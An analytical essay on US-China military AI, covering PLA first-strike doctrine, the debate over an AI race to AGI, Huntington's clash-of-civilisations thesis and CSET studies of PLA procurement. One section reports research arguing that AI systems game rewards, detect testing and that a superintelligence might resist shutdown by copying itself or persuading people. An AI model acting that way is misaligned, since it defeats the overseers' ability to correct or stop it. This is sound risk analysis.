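China's promise to strike only after being attacked depends on what it considers an attack. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science published in English in 2005, distinguishes a political "first shot" from a tactical one. It argues that a country may fire first on the battlefield once its sovereignty or territory has been violated. Since Beijing claims Taiwan, it could treat a declaration of independence as the political first shot and call an invasion a counterattack. That would be consistent with the promise as China defines it, so the promise does not protect Taiwan from invasion.

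The doctrine also fits poorly with "striking only after being attacked". Radars and command posts are easiest to hit before the other side has moved or hidden them, and an army that absorbs the first blow may lose the sensors it needs to reply. A PLA commander who followed that rule would therefore be at a serious disadvantage. American forces have the same incentive to strike early, but this doesn't show that either side plans to strike first.

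The same weapon can also look defensive in Beijing and offensive in Taipei without either side misunderstanding it. One example is a program that finds warships in satellite images and assigns missiles to them. In March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and the PLA could do little about it. For Beijing, the program would keep a foreign navy away from the Chinese coast, while for Taipei it would keep out the help that might defeat a blockade or a landing.

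Taiwan's weapons raise the same problem in reverse. In July 2025 its forces held their largest and longest annual exercise, according to the Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). The ten-day exercise included 22,000 reservists and practice against a landing with American HIMARS rocket launchers. Taipei sees those launchers as beach defences, but their longest-range missiles, which fly about 300 kilometres, can also hit ports and airfields on the Chinese mainland.

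Ships and troops give better clues to intentions than software does. Missiles can close the strait, but to occupy Taiwan China would also need landing craft, transport aircraft and soldiers who had practised using them. Analysts can count much of this in satellite images. The air force's strike-planning software could arrange waves of aircraft against an approaching fleet or Taiwan's airfields, and outsiders could not tell which without seeing the target list.

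## The cases against racing

Opponents of an AI race with China make two arguments, often in the same essay. The first is that the race is largely a Western invention, because China is not trying to beat the United States to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The second is that racing would be disastrous even if China were trying as hard as it could. Proof of a secret Chinese crash programme would refute the first argument but make the second more urgent. If there were a reliable way to control very powerful AI, the second argument would be weaker and the first would be unaffected.

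Both arguments are about AGI and superintelligence, as AI companies use those terms. They apply much less to drones and targeting software, which a country can build without AGI.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China and the United States are not in an AI race for global dominance. The story of such a race "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", he wrote in a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and he found that nearly everyone promoting the strong version of the idea was in the West. He does see a race to AGI between companies, most of them American. If he is right, an agreement among those companies might slow it more than a treaty with Beijing would.

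He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out their evidence in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025). They saw no sign that Beijing was funding an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority. Most of the influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. The government was instead working to spread AI through the economy under its AI+ Initiative.

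Evidence from 2026 mostly supports this. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports that the AI+ blueprint does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, but their companies invest a fraction of what Western companies do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The state has also not moved to concentrate the country's computing power, which Liu considers necessary for any serious state-led attempt to build AGI.

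The scattered computing power is better evidence than the plans, since a government with a secret crash programme would be unlikely to announce it in a five-year plan. But we would also expect computing power to be scattered if China wanted to race and couldn't. American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips. According to Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, it would make little sense for them to bet everything on computing power. If the shortage is why China isn't racing, that could change once Huawei and other domestic suppliers make enough good chips.

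Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree more directly. They accept that China is ahead at putting AI to use, but say it has "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". China funds large language models like America's, as well as AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect AI to human brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Liu takes the interest in embodied AI as a sign that Chinese scientists think of AGI differently from Silicon Valley, while CSET's researchers see it as another route to the same goal.

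Some of this disagreement is about what "racing" means. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it as acting mainly to speed up one's own AI development and reach AGI before others. By that definition, CSET's evidence shows that China is pursuing AGI but not that it is racing. A patient programme could still reach AGI first, particularly if work on robots turns out to lead there and work on language models doesn't.

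### How companies used the China argument

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the idea of an AI race with China through American lobbying. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the same research. In 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". At a 2018 Senate hearing about a political consultancy's harvesting of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg said that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind their Chinese competitors.

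Defence contractors used the argument to ask for more military spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Private investment in AI is far larger in the United States, so his claim could be true only of a narrower category, such as government spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

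Other companies wanted less regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later OpenAI sent the Trump administration AI policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every request, including looser copyright rules. OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Cabinet members now use similar language. In a clip from Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

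Companies have also drawn opposite policies from the premise that the United States must stay ahead of China. Anthropic says this requires restricting chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling them. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, so for him the race wouldn't end with AGI. The goal of beating China doesn't settle much about policy if it can justify both banning chip exports and allowing them.

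The lobbying record shows who gained from the race idea, but not whether the idea is false. Liu accepts that some of its supporters sincerely believe it, and China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 did not come from American lobbyists. A contract that followed a warning may have had other causes. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND under its former name, Open Philanthropy. They are two of the research groups that Liu thinks shaped the Biden administration's views.

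Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, attributes American policy more to theory than to lobbying. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he traces it to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI by controlling chips. Its early supporters wanted to prevent misuse by anyone. From about 2021 they concentrated on China, and officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

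Triolo's main evidence about China is that its most advanced AI companies are civilian, with "little or no links" to the military. Even if that is true, many of these companies publish their models openly, so the PLA could use one without any contact with its maker. Triolo also calls the race a "self-fulfilling prophecy", which implies that it has become at least partly real. His main worry is then war. If Beijing thought that American companies were close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. That danger would exist whether or not lobbyists had started the race, so Triolo makes both arguments.

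Talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. In July 2025 the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in the first line of its AI plan. At a conference in Shanghai, the American researcher Samm Sacks heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but American officials who want fewer rules use China as an argument in much the same way.

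### Three dangers of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that China does not yet appear to be racing. The dangers they describe would be at least as great if it were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered that case in their 2025 paper, accepting their opponents' assumptions for the sake of argument: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it could dominate the rest, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing. They argued that a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe even if all of these assumptions were true.

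The simplest danger is that the United States loses. At most one country can win, and a lead in AI is easy to steal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of cybersecurity on which only the top level would stop a determined, well-funded state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three. The winner might also need a very large lead. If AI improves gradually through many levels, a country with level 30 AI might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Needing such a large lead makes the race harder to win, though supporters of American superiority could take it as a reason to move faster.

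The second danger is war. A race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis and make the balance of power harder to judge. It could also persuade one side that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, and states have started wars to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues say a state might hold back because its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and because attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be extraordinarily risky. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

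They also answer James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. They accept that he may be right, but argue that leaders who wrongly feared a disarming strike might still fire too soon.

The third danger is new, and Rendall and colleagues consider it potentially the worst. Developers may not be able to make a superintelligent system pursue the goals they intended, which is known as the alignment problem. They train AI partly by rewarding it for good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The reward also shapes what a system does without revealing why it does it, so a model that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere. A superintelligent system could harm people without hating them or being conscious, for example by taking resources they need.

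Rendall and colleagues draw some of their evidence from existing systems, citing OpenAI's Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and noting that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them. For superintelligence itself, they have to rely on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 specialists, 40 per cent of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This suggests that the fear is widespread among people who know the field, though they could be wrong.

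Racing makes this danger worse by reducing the time researchers have to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, they have half as long. Safety researchers do need powerful models to study, as supporters of racing point out, but a race gives them less time with each one. Racing also encourages secrecy and makes warnings less useful. A test that shows a model is dangerous helps only if someone is willing to hold the model back, and a government may not be if it thinks losing the race would be worse.

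### A "healthy lead" and the off switch

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the alignment problem in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment, use part of that lead for safety work and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. He later started a fund that invests mainly in chips, data centres and energy.

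Rendall and colleagues think he takes too much for granted. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or lose power without doing more harm than Americans could bear. Washington would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and Trump's refusal to slow down in September 2026 suggests that his administration doesn't. Even an American victory might put superintelligence in the hands of a dictator at home.

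A later president might use the lead differently, so the point about Trump isn't decisive. The problem of a Chinese attack is harder to answer, because the more valuable the lead would be, the more reason China has to act before the United States gets it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

Another common objection is that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. Rendall and colleagues answer that a superintelligence would have a reason to stop them whatever its goals were, since it could not achieve those goals once it was off. It could copy itself across the internet, threaten critical systems or persuade someone to leave it running. This argument applies to a system far cleverer than any person. Companies can still switch off the models of 2026, but they might not notice the danger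 in time, or might not stop if they thought a rival would carry on.

Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is a good reason not to dismiss superintelligence, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

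### The problem of slowing down alone

Supporters of an American lead can answer that Chinese intentions may change faster than American industry could respond. China published its national AI plan only 16 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026, which warned of an intelligence explosion, suggests that people close to the leadership now take the idea seriously. That could make them more cautious or make them hurry. For now, China is not close to AI that automates its own development, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. But data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a country that waited for proof of a Chinese race might wait too long.

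The PLA also wants AI, as shown by Xi's July 2026 call for more unmanned and intelligent technology and by the air force's strike-planning system. This doesn't contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is writing about AGI, but his argument that the AGI race is exaggerated has very little bearing on whether Chinese drones could sink American ships.

The strongest reply is that a country that slows down alone can't be sure its rival will follow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use scores like those in the earlier drone example. They start with their opponents' view, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back while the other races. Racing is then better whatever the rival does. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the score for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not gain dominance. With these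 scores, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

The new scores help their case against racing less than this suggests. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both score 3. If the rival races, racing scores 1 and restraint 0. A country therefore never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races.

Restraint is better only if it changes what the rival does, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it would. Suppose America scores 3 if both countries hold back, 3 if it alone races, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If China were certain to race against a racing America, but would hold back with probability q if America held back, racing would score 1 and restraint would score 3q on average. Restraint would then be better if q were above one-third. If there were a 10 per cent chance of China holding back even against a racing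 America, racing would score 1.2 on average and q would have to be above 40 per cent. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

So racing carries the same danger whether or not China is racing now, but the case for the United States slowing down alone depends on how China would respond. The exception is for someone who thinks a mutual race would probably end in human extinction. They should score such a race far below zero, and might then prefer restraint even if China never slows down. But American restraint would remove only part of that risk, because a Chinese system could also escape control.

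### Sharing safety research

Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to put safety research first, both alone and with China. Their policy does not depend on unilateral restraint. They have doubts about more ambitious plans, such as a ban on superintelligence or an international monopoly on advanced AI. Governments would have to accept intrusive monitoring to verify a ban, and better algorithms might eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. A 2020 study counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not cover everyone. An international monopoly would face some of the same obstacles as the failed American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

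Joint safety research could succeed even if all of that failed, because no country gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. Triolo proposed something similar in The Cairo Review in 2025 and also called for direct talks on AGI between the US and Chinese governments. Trump and Xi launched a dialogue on AI the following year.

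Even without an agreement, the United States could publish what it learns about alignment. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when Washington shared information with Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. This proposal requires the least from China, since American methods could make a Chinese system safer even if Beijing promised nothing.

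The comparison with nuclear locks is imperfect because a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful, while a method that makes AI reliably follow its operators' intentions would also make it a better weapon. American officials may not want to give such a method to the PLA.

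## Are China and the West technological civilisations bound to clash?

People who argue for racing and people who argue against it both assume that governments could change course if they had good reason to. Others think the hostility comes from China and the West being different civilisations, with different values and, increasingly, different technology. If they are right, a treaty or a hotline might delay a clash without removing its cause.

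"Technocivilisation", a word some writers use for such a society, has no settled definition. It can mean a society that technology has reshaped, one whose values shape the machines it builds, or just a country with its own chips, software and standards. None of these definitions implies a war. Anyone predicting a clash also has to show that different cultures build different AI weapons, or that cultural difference itself makes countries more likely to fight. Critics separately claim that believing in a clash could help cause one, which could be true even if culture had no effect on weapons or wars.

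### Huntington's thesis

The usual starting point is Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993). Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that after the Cold War, culture would replace ideology and economics as the main source of conflict. He defined a civilisation as the broadest cultural group that people identify with, short of humanity. He counted seven or eight, including a Western one, a "Confucian" one centred on China and a Japanese one made up only of Japan. In 1996 he expanded the article into a book, *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order*.

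Huntington thought that growing contact between peoples made them more aware of their differences, and that religion was taking the place of local and national loyalties as modern life weakened them. He also thought culture was harder to compromise over than politics, writing that communists can become democrats but Russians cannot become Estonians. In a war, he expected states to side with "kin" countries from their own civilisation, so a local fight on the border between two civilisations could spread.

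Some of Huntington's article reads like an early description of today's chip controls. He saw a new kind of arms competition, in which China and several Muslim states built up their forces while the West tried to stop them instead of matching them. He advised the West to limit that build-up and keep its military superiority in East Asia. But he said he was offering hypotheses and not recommending conflict. He expected that the West would eventually have to accommodate other civilisations as they modernised without becoming Western.

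### How the idea reached AI

On 29 April 2019 Kiron Skinner, then head of policy planning at the US State Department, called the rivalry with China "a fight with a really different civilisation and a different ideology", according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *US-China Relations*. She added that China was the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian", a claim that overlooked the war with Japan. The Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Policy Leader Unfairly Criticized as Racist, Supporters Say* reports that she credited human rights accords with helping to undermine the Soviet Union, but concluded that a similar opening with China was not possible.

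People in the technology industry soon described AI in similar terms. In February 2025, Palantir's Shyam Sankar told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (quoted in Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Karp and Zamiska published *The Technological Republic* the same month.

Besides making an argument about deterrence, the book criticises Western culture. Karp and Zamiska write that Silicon Valley grew through military contracts, but that its engineers moved into consumer apps because educated Americans had stopped believing in a national project worth serving. They partly blame universities for no longer teaching Western civilisation as a shared inheritance. They want the state and the software industry to work together again to defend the West and rebuild some common belief in it. In a letter to shareholders that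 February, Karp also quoted Huntington's line that the West rose through its superiority in "applying organized violence" and not through its ideas.

But Karp and Zamiska worry mainly about the beliefs the West has lost. Their case for arming depends on the Chinese government being capable and hostile, whether or not that hostility comes from Chinese culture.

Chinese leaders publicly reject the idea of a clash. About two weeks after Skinner spoke, Xi said it was stupid to think one's own race and civilisation superior. In June the defence minister, Wei Fenghe, called the idea of a clash "racist and narrow-minded", according to The Washington Times (2019). In the same article, the newspaper accused Beijing of promoting Chinese civilisation as superior.

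They do think in terms of civilisations, though. Zhang Weiwei of Fudan University popularised the description of China as a "civilisation-state", a modern state that is also a continuous ancient culture and so need not follow Western models. Xi's Global Civilization Initiative of March 2023 asks countries to respect the diversity of civilisations and not to impose their own values on others. Huntington expected differences between civilisations to cause conflict, whereas Xi treats them as a reason for others to leave China alone. This suits the Party because it makes criticism of one-party rule look like disrespect for a culture.

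The Party extends the argument to technology. In *China's Civilizational AI Project*, Laruelle describes the Party's version of history, in which the West inherited the Greeks' urge to dominate nature. In this version, China never adopted that urge, and its Confucian and Daoist traditions let it reconcile nature and technology under the Party's guidance. Some of the Party's vocabulary is still Marxist, including "new quality productive forces", its term for what AI brings to the economy.

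### Do different cultures build different AI weapons?

Yuk Hui, a philosopher born in Hong Kong, makes a serious case that culture shapes technology. He argues that civilisations have had different ideas of what technology is for, and that mastering nature is only the Western idea. Laruelle uses Hui's argument to test the Party's claims, which hold up poorly. Hui thinks a real alternative would need a different purpose for technology, while the Party has mostly put Western-style development under a different authority.

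A difference in purpose is even harder to find in military software. A program that finds a destroyer in a satellite picture does the same job in Beijing as in Washington. The PLA's thinking about such software is itself partly Western, since it draws on the American campaign in the Gulf War and on the German philosopher Friedrich Engels.

The two countries also build AI with the same designs, chips and models. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published the residual network, a design that made much deeper image-recognition systems practical. Two years later researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. Engineers in both countries use both designs. For years the leading AI companies on both sides trained their models on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose main manufacturer is in Taiwan. In 2024 researchers at PLA institutions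 described adapting Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence. American companies build products on open Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen.

The two armed forces want some different things. The PLA hopes software will make up for officers who have never fought, and the Party worries about weapons that might not obey it. But any one-party state with an untested army might feel the same way, whatever its culture.

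Values are easier to see in chatbots. In early 2025 Povolny noted that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 would not discuss Tiananmen Square, while Google's Gemini listed Xi's human rights abuses but refused similar questions about Israel's prime minister. In a decision support system, a model that avoids politically awkward subjects might give a Chinese commander a misleading picture of how people in Taiwan would react to a landing. But the cause would be Beijing's censorship policy rather than Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and has no such policy.

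Neither side publishes the code of its weapons, so outsiders can't rule out subtler differences, such as the level of uncertainty at which a system requests human input. From what is visible, institutions and available parts explain the weapons better than culture does.

### Does cultural difference make war likelier?

A list of wars between civilisations means little without a baseline. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006), in *Identity and Conflict*, counted militarised disputes between states since the Second World War, ranging from threats of force to war. About 63 per cent were between countries of different civilisations, but about 84 per cent of all pairs of countries belong to different civilisations, so the figure does not support Huntington.

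Counting each pair of countries once per year, pairs from different civilisations had disputes in 1,708 of 430,613 cases, or 0.40 per cent. Pairs from the same civilisation had them in 982 of 81,170, or 1.21 per cent, about three times as often. Geography explains part of the gap, because neighbours have more to fight over and often share a culture. But after allowing for this and other influences, Gartzke and Gleditsch still found that culturally similar states were, if anything, more likely to fight.

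Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, tested Huntington's categories of civilisation on disputes from 1950 to 1992. After they accounted for relative power and whether two countries were neighbours, allies, democracies or trading partners, pairs from different civilisations were no more likely to have a dispute than other pairs. The West was the only civilisation whose members fought each other significantly less. Disputes between civilisations also became less common as the Cold War waned, although Huntington expected them to become more common.

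In *Clear and Present Strangers*, Henderson and Tucker (2001) looked at wars between states from 1816 to 1992. Before 1946, countries of similar civilisations were more likely to fight each other than countries of different ones. They found no significant relationship between civilisational difference and war during the Cold War, or from 1989 to 1992.

In *Try Again* (2000), Huntington objected that well over 90 per cent of the period Russett and colleagues studied was the Cold War, while his thesis was about what came afterwards. His figure is right, since only three of their 43 years came after 1989. He also objected that they had counted only conflicts between states, when most fighting since the Cold War has involved rebels or other armed groups, according to *The Clash of Civilizations?* (Che, 2019).

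His point about timing is fair, and it applies to the last four years Henderson and Tucker studied too. But in 1993 he also claimed that over the centuries differences among civilisations had produced "the most prolonged and the most violent conflicts". The result for 1816 to 1945 fits badly with that claim, although Henderson and Tucker measured how often wars began, not how long or bloody they were.

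Later studies covered more years. Chiozza (2002), in *Is There a Clash of Civilizations?*, found no support for Huntington in data from 1946 to 1997, including the first eight years after the Cold War. Che then came closer to the test Huntington had asked for by using conflicts from 1989 to 2015, including those between governments and armed groups. The results depended heavily on who defined the civilisations. On Huntington's map, only 95 of 1,378 observations with fighting crossed a civilisational line. When Che instead counted a conflict as cultural if either side presented the other as culturally different, the number rose to 828.

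Cultural difference did not make fighting more likely by either measure. However, Che included only pairs that fought at some point, and only the years from their first fighting to their last. This is a serious weakness, because the comparison can help explain why a conflict resumes but can't establish whether cultural difference starts conflicts.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Bove and Gokmen (2017), in *Cultural Distance and Interstate Conflicts*. They list four earlier studies that support Huntington to some degree, one of which found a higher risk of conflict between civilisations only after the Cold War, as he predicted. They argue that sorting countries into categories discards too much information, so they measured how far apart two countries are in language and values. In their main model, greater distance was associated with more disputes on all five measures, though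 one result was not statistically significant. The increases ranged from 10 to 129 per cent of the average risk. The largest came from value surveys that cover few countries, and Bove and Gokmen advise caution about that estimate.

The average risk was about 0.66 per cent a year for each pair, so an increase of 129 per cent would raise it to only about 1.5 per cent. Bove and Gokmen also found no significant effect on whether disputes escalated. If this holds for China and the United States, cultural differences might lead to more confrontations at sea but would not make them more likely to escalate into war. The data end around 2000, so Huntington could have objected to the period covered here as well.

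All this counts against Huntington's map more than against the idea that culture matters at all. The ordinary causes of rivalry between China and the United States are also all present. Both are powerful, they are not allies, only one is a democracy, and they are at odds over Taiwan. Heavy trade works against rivalry, but the situation would be dangerous even if the two countries had the same culture.

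### Taiwan, Japan and Ukraine

Taiwan is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries take sides by culture. Huntington wrote in 1993 that cultural similarity was bringing Taiwan and the mainland closer. Trade between them has grown enormously since then, but Taiwan has become a democracy that buys American weapons to defend itself against the PLA. In polls by National Chengchi University in Taipei, the share of people in Taiwan who call themselves only Chinese fell from about a quarter in 1992 to under 3 per cent in 2024, when more than 60 per cent called themselves only Taiwanese.

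Similarity may even add to the danger. *War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2016) found that closely related populations are more likely to fight. It suggests that such populations tend to want the same things, and that rulers have more reason to conquer people like their own because they should be easier to govern afterwards. Beijing claims Taiwan partly because it considers the people there Chinese. Its shared culture with Taiwan therefore explains a possible war better than its cultural differences with America do.

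Japan is awkward for Huntington's theory in another way. He wrote that the basic values of Japan and the United States "could hardly be more different", but he also called Japan an "associate member" of the West. The US-Japan alliance has continued for 35 years since the Soviet Union collapsed, and Japan has joined the American controls on chip-making equipment. In 1993 Huntington also thought that, if civilisation was what counted, violence between Russia and Ukraine should be unlikely. But Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

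Huntington allowed that people can change their identity, so a defender of his theory could say that Taiwan and Japan have moved towards the West. That may be true, but if a country's choice of allies decides which civilisation it belongs to, countries will always side with their own civilisation and the theory can't fail. Gartzke and Gleditsch make a similar criticism of Huntington's map, where the line between Catholic and Orthodox Europe seems to follow the fighting in the Balkans more than any religious difference. "The West" that faces China today is a group of allies, and several of them are in Asia.

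### Does talk of a clash help to cause one?

Kerry McInerney, a researcher on AI and race, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024) that the story of an AI arms race is harmful and builds on the myth of a clash of civilisations. She says it presents China and the United States as separate and opposed cultures, which makes cooperation hard to imagine. In her view, it also revives older images of Asians. One is the "Yellow Peril", the fear among Europeans and Americans that East Asians would overrun or control them. Another is "techno-Orientalism", which portrays Asian societies as technologically advanced but somehow less human. She asks policymakers and journalists to avoid this language.

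The Skinner episode gives her argument some support. If Americans believe China's culture rules out the sort of opening that helped with Moscow, they have little reason to look for one. They would also assume that China will never hold back, and that belief drives the security dilemma.

The best answer is that regimes and values differ, and that saying so is not prejudice. The Communist Party allows no rival party, censors criticism and commands the army. People in Taipei and many people in China have to take that into account. Project Syndicate's *Is Trump’s Trade War with China a Civilizational Conflict?* criticised Skinner from this position, arguing that the rise of a one-party dictatorship required a united defence of the liberal order, without talk of Caucasian and non-Caucasian civilisations. Another critic of Skinner, a former defence and intelligence official writing in War on the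 Rocks, saw no racial animus in her remark. McInerney could reply that language can do damage whatever the speaker intended.

During the Cold War, the United States spent four decades in an arms race with the Soviet Union, whose leaders were mostly white Europeans, and restricted the technology it could buy. So a rivalry this intense can arise without racial prejudice. Japan in the 1980s supports McInerney more. It was a democracy and an ally, yet Huntington himself noted that Americans reacted far more negatively to Japanese investment than to larger investments from Canada and Europe. He attributed this to culture, not race. Either way, the antipathy led to trade disputes but no arms race. The two cases suggest that power and type of government determine whether there is a military rivalry, while prejudice affects how people talk about it and who suffers.

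Taiwan is a practical test for telling claims about the Chinese regime from claims about the Chinese as a people. The claim that the Party censors its models is about the regime and does not apply to Taiwan, whereas the claim that the Chinese don't value freedom would have to hold there too, and it is false. Skinner's remark mixed the two kinds of claim, which is probably why people still argue about what she meant.

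It is much harder to show that such language has changed policy. An analysis of rhetoric can show that the old images are still in use, but not that Washington would have bought fewer drones without them. Trump and Xi started a dialogue on AI in 2026 despite years of this talk. A claim about the regime can also be exaggerated without being racist. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) cites critics who say the narrative overstates China's AI capabilities.

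Suspicion of people has had clearer effects. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. After five years of partial house arrest he went to China, where he led the country's missile programme. Many researchers in American AI laboratories today were born in China, and some of them could also move there.

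## What Chinese military purchasing records show

Arguments about China's intentions and culture do not show how far its military AI has come. The PLA keeps the performance of its systems secret, but it has to buy many of the parts. Its units advertise some of these purchases on a public procurement website, partly to attract commercial companies that have never worked for the military. The advertisements describe the work so that companies can bid, and foreign researchers can read them too.

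A purchase usually begins with a request, or tender, in which a unit describes what it wants. After choosing a supplier, the unit may publish an award notice with the winner's name and often the price. Requests are good evidence of what PLA officers want, but award notices are better evidence of what they will pay for. Even after a contract is signed, the software may go unused.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published three large studies of these records. In the first, published in 2021, CSET reviewed more than 66,000 records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. That was about 1.9 per cent of the public contracts examined, which the South China Morning Post puts at about 18,300. The PLA seemed most interested in intelligence analysis, predicting equipment breakdowns, information warfare, and helping autonomous vehicles navigate and recognise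 targets. CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military.

### What the PLA asked for

For their February 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found the requests using a list of Chinese keywords and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that checked each document against a fixed definition and translated the requests into English. The researchers then read a large number themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for drones and robots to later papers.

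Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, because many had several purposes and others gave too little detail. Their statement that the PLA emphasised submarines is therefore a judgement from reading the documents rather than a measured share. Outsiders can't easily check it, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues cite none of them individually, given the sensitivity of the material. For its 2021 study, by contrast, CSET had put the raw contract data online.

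Many of the requests were for decision support. Some units wanted software to predict unrest, political tension or natural disasters from news, social media and business data. Others wanted help with setting objectives and allocating forces. One asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). American officers divide targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concerned the early steps of finding, identifying and tracking.

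At sea, the PLA wanted to track ships by combining data from many sensors, and to recognise submarines from sonar recordings. American submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones and could do great damage to an invasion fleet. Detection software needs a baseline of the sea without submarines, so PLA units asked for models of ordinary ocean noise, salinity and temperature. Temperature matters because sound bends where warm water meets cold, which can hide a submarine from sonar. The same data are useful for fishing and weather forecasts, but Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the buyer is the PLA. That seems fair, particularly since CSET had already found a focus on undersea surveillance in contracts from 2020.

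The requests about satellites are harder to interpret. PLA units wanted algorithms to calculate a satellite's orbit and orientation, detect when it behaved oddly and interfere with its signals. Some of this would help the PLA attack American satellites, which it has good reason to want to disable at the start of a war. But these requests were short, and an "algorithm" for calculating orbits may be ordinary physics without AI. The Chinese phrase for "target detection" is also the normal term for any software that finds objects in a picture. Probasco and colleagues note both problems and say they included doubtful cases.

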